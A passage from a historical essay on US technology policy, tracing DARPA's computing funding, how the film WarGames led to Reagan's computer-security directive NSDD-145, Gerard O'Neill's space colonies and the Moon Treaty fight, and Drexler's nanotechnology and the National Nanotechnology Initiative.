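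Money became tight from 1985, when Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law to reduce the federal deficit. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI funding. His successor, Barry Boehm, restored it but chose smaller projects, such as analysing documents for intelligence agencies. Meanwhile Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel machines, had started out trying to build computers for AI, but he gave up on matching the two and pursued speed for its own sake. By the early 1990s DARPA was calling its main effort "high performance computing" and aiming it at large scientific problems. The shift was gradual, as Squires followed the part of the programme that was working.

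The Japanese project's engineers built parallel computers that ran programs written in formal logic, but not the machine that Congress had feared. The computers had little commercial success, and the American computer industry did not lose its lead to them.

### WarGames and the computer-security directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a schoolboy breaks into the computer of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, from his bedroom. He thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

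According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan put down his notes during a meeting with cabinet members and congressmen and described the plot of *WarGames*. MEL Magazine dates the meeting to 8 June. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question set off studies and meetings that led, fifteen months later, to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). He told Knowledge at Wharton that it took ten months, but Reagan signed the directive on 17 September 1984, which fits fifteen.

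Government documents fit this timetable but do not mention the film. A note dated 7 September 1983, in the CIA's file on an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records that a National Security Council staff member had assembled a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. It also records that the group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The new draft also covered computers, which the note's author thought changed the policy's scope significantly. The author also thought the draft's larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, was controversial.

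Officials might have updated a six-year-old telecommunications directive anyway. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) cites the spread of microelectronics and the threat from foreign states, terrorists and criminals as reasons for the new policy. Congress was hearing similar warnings. Its auditors called for a comprehensive policy in October 1983, in testimony summarised as GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983), and a House subcommittee published a report on computer security in April 1984. Both came too late to have led to the White House group's creation, but they suggest that computer security would soon have reached the President.

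The film best explains the directive's timing and perhaps its addition of computers. The NSA stood to gain from that addition. Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey gave Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a former NSA analyst who was the Pentagon's liaison to the agency. Latham became the directive's main author. According to the CIA note, the NSA also prepared the first draft that the group discussed.

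Reagan's directive made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government systems that handled classified or other sensitive national security information. Officials were to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies. Kaplan also writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including those of companies and private citizens, which is broader than the text.

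Even so, the agency's reach alarmed Congress. In October 1986 the committee running the policy issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which covered federal computers holding material that was not secret. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat who objected to giving a spy agency such power by classified decree, sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987 to override the directive. The act gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsibility for setting security standards for most unclassified federal computers. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive that limited the NSA's role to national security systems. The National Security Council (1992) later released part of it.

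## Space settlement: O'Neill's colonies, NASA and the Moon Treaty, 1974 to now

In the autumn of 1969, Gerard O'Neill, McCray's archetypal visioneer, asked his first-year students at Princeton whether a planet was the right place for a growing civilisation. NASA was then urging President Nixon to follow Apollo with a space station and a voyage to Mars. Two years earlier, O'Neill had been a finalist in the agency's astronaut selection, but it had turned him down. He had the students work out how large a rotating vessel holding air, soil and people in space could be, and they found that a steel shell could be several miles across. O'Neill continued the calculations at night and at weekends. Peer-reviewed journals rejected his article for years, according to *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), a history of the citizens' movement for spaceflight. The magazine *Physics Today* published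 it in September 1974.

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model of population, food, resources, industry and pollution to argue that growth could not continue much beyond 2100. The oil embargo of 1973 made many readers take the warning seriously. O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, replied that the limits applied only to people who stayed on Earth. He wrote that the human race could grow to at least 20,000 times its size if it built homes from the asteroids.

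O'Neill chose that figure as a worst case. The world's population was growing by 1.98 per cent a year, and at that rate it takes about 505 years to grow 20,000-fold. He estimated that the asteroid belt held enough material to last that long. But a population growing at that rate doubles every 35 years, so a second asteroid belt would have lasted only 35 years more. Space settlement would only postpone the limits, and O'Neill hoped that people would slow their growth long before they used up the asteroids.

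### Spin, lunar soil and electricity

O'Neill's largest colony was designed as a pair of cylinders, each four miles across and about twenty miles long. Strips of land would alternate with long windows, and mirrors outside would reflect sunlight through them to create day and night. The cylinders would spin to simulate gravity.

A person standing on the inner wall of a spinning cylinder feels pressed against it because the wall keeps pushing them away from a straight path. Their acceleration is ω²r, where r is the radius in metres and ω is the rate of turning in radians per second. O'Neill's largest cylinder had a radius of 3,200 metres, so matching Earth's gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared requires ω to be the square root of 9.8 ÷ 3,200, or about 0.055. A full turn is 2π radians, so the cylinder would turn once every 114 seconds.

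Smaller colonies have to spin faster to produce the same artificial gravity. O'Neill's first model, for 10,000 people, had a radius of only 100 metres and would turn about three times a minute, which could make people dizzy if they commuted between the spinning town and weightless factories. A 1975 summer study set tighter limits on rotation and chose a ring 1.8 kilometres across, which would turn once a minute.

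The first colony would weigh about 500,000 tonnes, far too much to launch from Earth. O'Neill proposed to take 98 per cent of it from the Moon, because moving a kilogram from there to the building site needed less than a twentieth of the energy of moving it from Earth. The Moon also has no air to slow a projectile, so an electric track could accelerate buckets of soil over about ten kilometres to 2.4 kilometres a second, fast enough to escape lunar gravity. Workers would process the soil at L5, a point 60 degrees behind the Moon on its orbit. A colony could stay near that point indefinitely. Hydrogen, machinery and other supplies would come from Earth.

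The colonists also needed something to sell. In 1968 the engineer Peter Glaser had suggested that satellites could collect sunlight around the clock and beam the energy down as microwaves, but such huge satellites would be expensive to launch. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, O'Neill (1975) told a House subcommittee that colonists could build them from lunar soil and repay the cost of the colony by selling the electricity. Because oil prices were high, this gave Congress a practical reason to consider the idea.

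### The price of a launch

O'Neill first estimated that a colony would cost about $31 billion, slightly less than Apollo. More than half of that was for transport from Earth, which he assumed would cost $425 a pound (about $940 a kilogram) delivered to L5. He based this price on an estimate by Robert Wilson of NASA and two people at Princeton of $190 to $400 a pound for reusable rockets with the engines NASA was developing for the space shuttle, and allowed a little more.

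Other estimates came out much higher, mainly because their authors expected the builders to need more from Earth. In 1975 dollars they were:

| Estimate | Cost of the first colony | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill, 1974 | $33 billion | Oxygen atmosphere, no crew changes, few supplies |
| NASA's Marshall centre, January 1975 | $200 billion | New heavy launcher, nitrogen in the air, frequent crew changes |
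| Marshall, April 1975 | $140 billion | The same, without the new launcher |
| Ames summer study, 1975 | $191 billion | Ten million tonnes of shielding against radiation, from the Moon |

O'Neill told Congress that $100 billion was a fair guess, give or take $50 billion. Marshall later raised its figure to $260 billion, in an estimate that PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) called the most comprehensive available.

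The Ames participants set out their economics in *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, a chapter of their report. They assumed that the shuttle would carry people to low Earth orbit for the equivalent of $440 a kilogram and that a larger rocket, built with shuttle technology, would carry freight for $200. At those prices, transport came to $114 billion of the $191 billion. Annual income from electricity would overtake annual spending in the 28th year. Over 70 years, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, the benefits came to 1.02 times the costs, even assuming a second, cheaper shuttle, so a cost overrun of more than about 2 per cent would have meant a loss.

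Shuttle flights cost far more than NASA had promised. Law, in *Where's My Orbital Habitat?*, reports that NASA had promised 50 flights a year at about $10 million each. It never managed more than nine in a year, and the programme's 135 flights cost $196 billion, or about $1.5 billion each. At 30 tonnes a flight, that is nearly $50,000 a kilogram. The Ames figure covered only launch and fuel, so the comparison is rough, but the actual price was still more than twenty times higher after inflation. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT design of 1976, added the colony's launches to 582 shuttle flights that NASA already planned. O'Neill had been careful about steel, soil and sunlight, which he could check, but for launch prices he relied on NASA, which was promising cheap flights to win support for the shuttle.

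### NASA's small grants and Senator Proxmire

Robert Freitag, who ran NASA's advanced programmes, gave O'Neill his first grant: $25,000 for six months. O'Neill told Congress that NASA and the National Science Foundation had provided about $40,000 in 1975. Hans Mark, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center in California, also paid for that summer's ten-week study. O'Neill was its technical director, and NASA lists nineteen professors, six students and three volunteers among the participants.

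NASA's head, James Fletcher, was open to space colonies but cautious. L-5 News' *Hudson Institute Predicts Building of Space Colonies* (1975) reprints a speech in which he said NASA should not ignore the idea, but that the public would not see why it should pay $100 billion for a colony. In his foreword to the Ames report, *Space Settlements*, Fletcher (1976) called the study a "mind-stretcher" and warned that settlement was "not an authorized program".

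O'Neill testified to the House in July 1975 and to the Senate in January 1976. In December 1977 Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, introduced a resolution that mentioned "self-sustaining communities in space" as a possible achievement by 2000. The committee held hearings on it but took no further action. In October 1978 President Carter's White House ruled out another project on the scale of Apollo.

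Publicity also made an enemy of William Proxmire, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee that set NASA's budget. After the television programme *60 Minutes* showed paintings of farmland and families inside a colony in October 1977, he said he would not give a penny to "this nutty fantasy" (Michaud has "not one cent"). According to Law, Proxmire then got his committee to cut $5 million for "space industrialization", which would have paid for work on lunar launchers and life support. NASA ended its support for research on space manufacturing in September 1979.

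Law argues that NASA did not much mind. By his account, its managers liked to announce bold studies and then give them up during budget negotiations, which protected the shuttle and made the agency look disciplined. This is an interpretation, but it fits the sums involved and Fletcher's caution. NASA had spent very little to use O'Neill's vision as an appealing destination for the shuttle, and had never committed to building a colony.

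Solar power satellites got further, but O'Neill was not the main reason. Glaser had promoted them to Congress in 1973, and after the oil embargo federal energy officials set up their own task force. NASA and the Department of Energy then jointly studied the idea from 1977 to 1980, with encouragement from Boeing and Rockwell. O'Neill's contribution was to urge the use of lunar material.

In 1978 Ronnie Flippo, whose Alabama district included NASA's Marshall centre, got a $25 million bill for further studies of solar power satellites through the House, but the Senate did not pass it. Carter's budget of January 1980 included no money for them. Flippo won authorisation for $5.5 million, and O'Neill's supporters organised a telephone campaign with 500 to 700 volunteers, but House appropriators refused the money. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised against spending anything on development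 for ten years. George Hazelrigg, an engineer who had analysed the satellites, blamed lobbying by fusion researchers and energy companies, but their cost was a sufficient reason not to fund them. Even in 2024, when launches were much cheaper, NASA analysts estimated that electricity from two designs would cost 12 to 80 times as much as power from clean sources on the ground.

### The Moon Treaty

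Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics company in Tucson, founded the L5 Society in August 1975 to promote O'Neill's colonies. They promised to disband it at a mass meeting held in a colony. The society had 126 members that November and about 3,500 four years later, among them environmentalists, libertarians, science-fiction readers and O'Neill's former assistant Eric Drexler. O'Neill worried about bad publicity and kept the Hensons at a distance. The society is best known for helping to stop the United States from ratifying the Moon Treaty.

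The Soviet Union had proposed an agreement on the Moon in 1971. On 3 July 1979 the United Nations committee on outer space approved a compromise text, which Dula, a Houston lawyer who opposed it, called one of the most far-reaching international agreements ever written. It applied to the other bodies of the solar system too, and the dispute centred on Article XI:

- The Moon and its natural resources were "the common heritage of mankind".
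- No state, company or person could own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place".
- Governments undertook to set up an international regime for mining when it was "about to become feasible".
- The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for the countries that had contributed to exploration.

People who hoped to build towns out of lunar soil had obvious reasons to object to the Moon Treaty, but they had no lobbyist in Washington. Keith Henson had read about one who might share their interests, Leigh Ratiner, a former chief American negotiator on deep-sea minerals who was now lobbying against the mining provisions of a draft treaty on the law of the sea. When Carolyn Henson telephoned him in August 1979, he told her that he could defeat the Moon Treaty for about $100,000, and the campaign eventually succeeded for less. Before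 it began, the society's board argued over whether to go ahead. Jerry Pournelle, a science-fiction writer, reportedly thought the cause was lost, and an international lawyer on the board supported the treaty.

Ratiner (1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*) asked a House subcommittee to consider what "common heritage" had come to mean for the deep seabed, to which the United Nations had applied the phrase in 1970. After a decade of negotiation, diplomats had drafted a Seabed Authority that would control all mining and limit production. An assembly with one vote per country would set its policy. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the executive council, and no court could review the authority's discretionary decisions. Four mining consortia had developed the technology but said they could not keep investing under those rules. Ratiner predicted that governments would end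 up with a similar body for the Moon.

The treaty's text left room for a milder outcome, since it did not forbid mining and negotiators had not yet designed the regime that would govern it. In Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*, a State Department official said, "You'll still be able to make a buck off the moon." L5 News (1980) reported that a witness at later Senate hearings favoured signing with a statement of how the United States understood the terms. Ratiner was right about the seabed draft, though, and investors had little reason to prefer an unknown regime to none.

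Ratiner and a few volunteers, including Drexler, briefed congressional staff. Ratiner has said that the society made him more credible because he could claim to speak for citizens acting on principle rather than companies with money at stake. John Breaux, a Louisiana congressman who already opposed parts of the sea treaty, helped him. Ratiner also drafted a letter for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and in November 1979 its leading members, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance urging him not to sign the Moon Treaty. Aerospace companies bought advertisements against it.

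American diplomats still voted for the Moon Treaty at the United Nations, which adopted it on 5 December 1979. President Carter then ordered a review. According to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), the State Department's legal adviser conceded at Senate hearings in July 1980 that the government would not sign before the following year. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and the United States has never signed.

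The society claimed credit for the treaty's defeat. In an advertisement in its magazine, L5 News (1980), opponents of the treaty said that without them the administration would have signed it and rushed it through the Senate. But Thomas Heppenheimer, a writer on space colonies and an early L5 activist, described the society as "the tail on a very large dog". Michaud judges that members of Congress, and Ratiner himself, acted mainly to protect seabed mining, and that the treaty had few organised defenders.

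The law of the sea treaty raised the same dispute with no space colonists involved. Reagan refused to sign it in 1982, mainly because of its mining rules, and he would very probably have refused the Moon Treaty too. The society's effect was therefore limited to the twelve months before he took office, when Carter could have signed. A signature without Senate approval would not have bound the United States, but it would have made the Moon Treaty harder to disown. The Moon Treaty came into force in 1984 among a handful of countries, none of which had put people into space on its own rockets.

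### Pournelle's council and Reagan's missile-defence speech

In 1980 Pournelle organised the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy, an offshoot of the L5 Society. It met at the home of the novelist Larry Niven, near Los Angeles, and brought together writers such as Robert Heinlein, engineers, astronauts and retired officers. They sent Reagan's advisers papers calling for missile defences in space. In a speech on 23 March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative. Pournelle and Niven later said the council had helped to shape the speech.

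The council had access, and Reagan proposed what it wanted, but he had been interested in missile defence before the council existed. In July 1979 he visited NORAD's headquarters and learned that the country could not stop even one incoming missile. His adviser Martin Anderson proposed missile defence to him in a memorandum the next month. Others were urging it too, including the physicist Edward Teller and the retired general Daniel Graham, who also took part in Pournelle's council.

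The events just before the speech also point away from the council. On 11 February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were struggling to get a new missile through Congress, told Reagan that they favoured more work on missile defence. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, and a few colleagues wrote the passage in the days before the broadcast, with help from Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth. Reagan named no weapon and did not say that the defences would be in space, so nothing in the text is distinctive of the council's plans. For *WarGames*, there are accounts of what Reagan asked and which general he asked, but the council's supporters have no comparable account. The council probably helped to make missile defence familiar to Reagan's circle, but there is no good evidence that it shaped the speech.

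Policy also influenced the advocates of space settlement. According to *The Visioneers*, a Space Review article on McCray's book about O'Neill and Drexler, the L5 Society turned towards commerce and military projects in the early 1980s, especially after Reagan announced his missile defence programme. Keith Henson came to support missile defence because he thought it might speed up space settlement.

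### Readers who became founders

O'Neill died in 1992 without seeing a colony, but he had younger readers, including Jeff Bezos. Bezos spoke in favour of space colonies in his high-school graduation speech in 1982, according to The Space Review. He then studied at Princeton, where O'Neill was teaching, and in 2000 he founded the rocket company Blue Origin with money from Amazon. In 2019, while presenting a lunar lander, he showed paintings of rotating cylinders, credited O'Neill, and proposed moving heavy industry off Earth, as O'Neill had in 1974.

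The written record linking Bezos to O'Neill is strong, because Bezos stated the idea at eighteen, long before he had a company to promote. It is less clear that O'Neill led him to build rockets, since Bezos had also watched the first Moon landing as a child and loved *Star Trek*. Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX in 2002 with a different destination in mind, Mars, also concluded that he needed cheap, reusable rockets, and he had them flying regularly years before Blue Origin reached orbit. O'Neill's influence shows most clearly in the reason Bezos gives for the work and in his preference for artificial worlds over planets.

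O'Neill also influenced the law directly. Reagan appointed him to the National Commission on Space, chaired by Thomas Paine, which recommended in 1986 that the country work towards settlements beyond Earth. Two years later Congress declared that extending human life into space, "leading ultimately to the establishment of space settlements", would serve the general welfare. George Brown, a California congressman and an ally of the L5 Society, sponsored the measure, which required NASA to write reports but not to build a colony. In 2017 Congress added "potential human habitation on another celestial body" to the goals of human spaceflight.

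A 2015 law that lets American citizens own the resources they extract in space may matter more to companies. Ratiner and the L5 Society had feared losing that right. In 2020 President Trump ordered officials to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Treaty as customary international law.

Talk of settlement is common again, and it is better funded. Bezos predicted in October 2025 that millions of people would live in space within a couple of decades, and that companies would build giant data centres there to use the constant sunlight. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket had first reached orbit in January 2025. In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city on the Moon". Both companies are building lunar landers under NASA contracts. Blue Origin won its contract, worth $3.4 billion, in 2023.

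In December 2025 Trump ordered NASA to land Americans on the Moon by 2028 and to have the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030. In March 2026 NASA announced a plan to spend about $20 billion on a Moon base over seven years. The planned budget is several hundred thousand times what O'Neill received in 1975, but NASA intends the base for visiting crews on the Moon's surface, while O'Neill had begun by asking his students to look for an alternative to planetary surfaces.

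## Nanotechnology as a promise: from Drexler's book to the national initiative, 1986–2000

Two years after he helped to lobby against the Moon Treaty, Eric Drexler published a four-page paper about building things out of molecules. Nineteen years later, the United States announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates federal research on matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Drexler had done more than anyone else to make "nanotechnology" a familiar word. Some of his supporters believe that Congress provided money for his vision, but officials gave it to other people.

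### Building with molecules

Chip-makers shrink their products by drawing ever finer patterns on a surface, so they always handle atoms in large crowds. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting from the other end, with the molecular machines that living cells already contain. Ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that genetic material specifies, and bacteria swim with the help of a rotary motor. Drexler thought engineers could copy such parts and then improve on them in three stages:

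1. Design new proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. Combine them into a device that can hold a reactive molecule and put it in an exact place.
3. Use that device to make a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, which could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, so designing new ones looked hopeless. Drexler argued that an engineer did not need to understand every protein. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10<sup>1300</sup> different sequences. If only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, there would still be 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from. This calculation does not show how to find one, but Drexler expected engineers to improve their chances by placing charged or water-repelling groups where they would hold the chain in shape.

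Exact placement would also change how chemists make things. In a flask, molecules collide at random and react only when they meet at a suitable angle with enough energy. With a machine that held the molecules in place, chemists could choose which bond to make or break by its position alone. Supporters call this positional chemistry.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for the general public, Drexler called these machines assemblers. He imagined each one as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm would follow instructions on a molecular tape and add atoms, or small groups of atoms, to an unfinished object.

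A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Manufacturing this way would take vast numbers of assemblers, so Drexler proposed that they build each other. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint his calculation in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He assumed that a complete replicator, with its arms, tape reader and computer, would contain a billion atoms and place a million atoms a second. It would therefore copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy then started copying too, the number of replicators would double each round. After ten hours, or 36 rounds, there would be 2<sup>36</sup> of them, about 68.7 billion.

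Together, those 68.7 billion replicators would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, or 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kilograms each, if their atoms weighed as much as carbon atoms on average. But after 66 rounds of copying, a little over 18 hours, they would weigh more than a tonne. If copying took ten times as long, they would still pass a tonne in under eight days. If half of all attempts failed at the original speed, it would take about 31 hours.

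The calculation leaves out supplies. A tonne of replicators needs at least a tonne of suitable chemicals, along with energy and a way to get rid of heat, so growth would stop when any of these ran short. The calculation also starts with a working replicator, and building the first one is the hard part.

Richard Jones, a British physicist, questions the move from proteins to stiff machines in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He argues that the machines in cells do not work like scaled-down gears and factories, because physics in water at the nanoscale is so different from physics at our scale. Water molecules constantly jostle a protein, and cells make use of the jostling. Drexler meant his later machines to work without water, so this objection makes living cells poor evidence for them but does not show that they are impossible.

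Drexler looked for better evidence in physics. His 1991 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, developed methods for analysing molecular-scale moving parts, and he turned it into a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). He also moved away from swarms of assemblers. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986 to promote the ideas in *Engines of Creation*, describes his later design as a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven. Small machines inside it would make blocks, and larger machines at each level would join the blocks from the level below. If each level joined a thousand pieces, ten levels could combine 10<sup>30</sup> of them, more than the number of atoms in a car.

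Nobody has built such a factory. A 2026 review, *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, reports little success with the hard nanomachines that Drexler first described and contrasts them with the many kinds of nanomachines that already exist in biology.

### Gore, Roco and the case for a programme

In June 1992 Senator Al Gore, just back from the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, invited Drexler to a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. McCray (2005) reports in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a study of how the NNI won its funding, that Drexler told the subcommittee that controlling matter molecule by molecule could lead to cleaner manufacturing, raise living standards and use fewer resources. Gore was enthusiastic. The hearing is the most promising documented link between Drexler and the White House, because Gore became vice-president seven months later. But McCray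 reports nothing that Gore then did to fund nanotechnology, and President Clinton did not announce an initiative until more than seven years after the hearing.

Meanwhile, many scientists were hostile. One critic told *Science* in 1991 that "you might as well call it nanoreligion". McCray treats such remarks as boundary work, scientists' efforts to separate real science from what they think is not. Drexler's associations made that distinction easier to draw. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reports that he was an adviser to Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

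The boundary was not complete. At the Foresight Institute's conference in November 1998, more than 120 of the roughly 300 registrants came from universities or government laboratories, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science, sponsored a forum. Drexler attacked his critics in his speech and joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one.

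Mihail Roco, a Romanian-born mechanical engineer who had joined the NSF in 1990, built the programme. He began with a programme of about $3 million on making nanoscale particles. McCray describes him as determined to strip nanotechnology of exaggerated claims and make it a national priority. In May 1997 he and two colleagues, Richard Siegel and Evelyn Hu, held a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, to assess the country's position in the field. Participants estimated federal spending at $115 million for fiscal 1997, more than half of it from the NSF, and noted that Japan and Europe already had comprehensive programmes. Hu later told McCray that some scientists had been uncomfortable because Roco seemed to have decided beforehand that the United States was doing too little.

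Roco then chaired a group of officials from several agencies, which spent 1998 working out a plan. The campaign's language became less sober as it grew. In April 1998 Neal Lane, the physicist who headed the NSF and soon became Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee that nanoscale science was the field most likely to produce "the breakthroughs of tomorrow". He mentioned tiny medical probes and manufactured objects that could repair themselves. McCray thinks the self-repairing objects came straight from Drexler's writings. They do resemble Drexler's ideas, but McCray has no document showing where Lane got the idea.

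On 11 March 1999 Roco presented a plan to spend about $500 million in fiscal 2001 to Lane and Thomas Kalil, Clinton's deputy assistant for technology and economic policy. After two hours his proposal had beaten rival initiatives, and Lane and Kalil had become its advocates inside the White House.

In June the House science committee heard from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms. Smalley is the clearest link between Drexler's book and the NNI. Toumey (2008) reports in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* that Smalley used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave Drexler's books to decision-makers at Rice. In 2003, during a bitter public argument with Drexler, Smalley acknowledged that *Engines of Creation* had got him interested in nanotechnology.

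Smalley's case for the money, however, had little to do with assemblers. He spoke about his own cancer and the treatments that research might produce. Nanotechnology was "intrinsically small science", he said, so the money would go to individual researchers rather than one or two giant laboratories. He also expected nanotechnology to draw students into science, as Sputnik had drawn his generation. He wanted somebody to declare that the country was going to pursue it.

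### The speech and the money

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech on 21 January 2000. He described materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and tests that could detect tumours only a few cells across. None of these requires an assembler, the molecule-building machine Drexler had proposed. Clinton said some of the goals could take twenty years or more to reach, which was why the government should fund them. He credited the physicist Richard Feynman, who had taught at Caltech, with the idea of arranging atoms one by one.

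| Fiscal year | Federal spending on nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million |
| 2000 | $270 million |
| 2001, requested | $495 million |
| 2001, approved | $465 million |
| 2004 | Almost $1 billion |

Clinton proposed a government-wide increase of $227 million, or 84 per cent, in nanotechnology spending, according to the White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000). McCray wrongly presents the increase as the NSF's alone. Spending had more than doubled in the three years before the initiative began. Some of that earlier rise may reflect agencies counting existing work as nanotechnology, a practice that would also make the later growth look larger than it was.

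Congress liked the idea but worried about how it would work. Christopher Bond, the Missouri Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the NSF's budget, told officials "count me skeptical" about programmes spanning several agencies. Others feared that the initiative would take money from existing research. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an article in *Wired* warning about self-replicating machines, but McCray found no direct evidence that it affected the budget debate.

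Industry support was more important. One participant told McCray that lobbying by companies, especially chip-makers, was a "critical factor" that summer. Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, liked the prospect of new research centres in states that received little federal research money, such as his own, Mississippi. In August the spending bills still fell short of Clinton's request (American Institute of Physics, 2000), but in the autumn Congress approved most of it.

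That summer, Roco's group published a plan that turned the promises into tasks for existing laboratories, as one would expect from the promise-requirement cycle. It listed "Grand Challenges" in materials, electronics and biological sensors for agencies to fund together, and called for $177 million of basic research by individual scientists and small teams.

### Feynman as a founder

Clinton was praising "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a talk Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959. Feynman described what the laws of physics allowed, including shrinking text 25,000 times, making computer parts 10 to 100 atoms across, and arranging atoms individually. He also proposed mechanical hands that would build smaller hands, which would build still smaller ones. Shortly before the talk, a friend had told him about a 1942 story by Robert Heinlein in which an inventor makes such hands, so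 the founding text of nanotechnology probably owes something to science fiction.

To find out whether Feynman's talk had caused anything, Toumey chose three achievements that most specialists consider crucial. The scanning tunnelling microscope, invented at IBM in the early 1980s, moves a fine needle over a surface and detects individual atoms by a tiny electric current. The related atomic force microscope followed in 1986. A few years later, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used a tunnelling microscope to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. Toumey then looked for Feynman's influence on these achievements in two kinds of evidence.

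He began by counting citations of the talk in scientific journals and found three in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. The talk did not receive ten in a single year until 1992, after all three achievements.

Toumey also wrote to the scientists. Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the tunnelling microscope with Gerd Binnig, said that Feynman had influenced the work "not whatsoever" and that neither had heard of the talk until a couple of years after their first publication. Binnig said he had never read it. Calvin Quate, who helped to develop the atomic force microscope, gave a similar answer. Eigler had read the talk as a student and went back to it within weeks of first moving atoms. He found it very close to his own thinking but said it had not influenced the technical side of his work. Four other prominent researchers said it had not influenced their work.

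Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Citations don't record conversations, and one member of the Caltech community told Toumey that people there had discussed the talk much more than they cited it. Scientists asked in 2004 about work from the 1980s may have forgotten things, and few like to admit that someone else had their idea first. But the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, and here they agree. Toumey's method can also detect influence where it exists. Feynman had offered $1,000 to anyone who could shrink a page of a book 25,000 times, and in 1985 Thomas Newman and Fabian Pease of Stanford University did it with the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* and wrote to claim the prize. Michael Roukes, a physicist at Caltech, credits the talk with inspiring two decades of his research.

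Toumey compares Feynman to Gregor Mendel, who discovered the rules of heredity decades before other scientists found them independently. Both men had the ideas first but did not cause most of the later work. Interest in Feynman's talk grew once the field of nanotechnology existed. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told Toumey that most people in the field had become excited for their own reasons and then "leaned on Feynman as part of their justification".

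Even a sceptic can overstate the influence of *Engines of Creation*. In *Apostolic Succession*, an earlier magazine version of the study, Toumey (2005) wrote that the interest the book had aroused in Smalley eventually led to his Nobel Prize. But Smalley won it for a discovery made in 1985, the year before the book came out.

Drexler, too, was already forming his ideas when he came across a mention of Feynman's talk in a magazine while looking for references for his 1981 paper. Toumey ran the same tests on that paper and found little sign that it had influenced the three achievements. But Carl Pabo, a protein scientist, told Toumey that the paper was a key source of his motivation for thinking about protein design.

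### Did others hijack Drexler's programme?

These tests measure influence on laboratories, but a text can sway a budget without anyone citing it in a journal. Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis, thinks *Engines of Creation* did this. He wrote there, around the talk's fiftieth anniversary, that members of Congress seemed to have Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in mind when they voted billions for research, but that none of the money had gone to it.

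Jones calls this kind of story "misleading at almost every point". In the version he attacks, Feynman set out a coherent vision, Drexler popularised it, the government funded it, and chemists and materials scientists then hijacked the money to make stain-resistant trousers. Jones argues that Feynman offered only a loose set of ideas, and that the story gives Drexler too little credit because his main inspiration was biology, which Feynman had barely touched. The story is also parochial. Jones estimated that the United States did only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology, and said that researchers in China, Korea and Japan were pursuing their own work without caring about the American quarrel.

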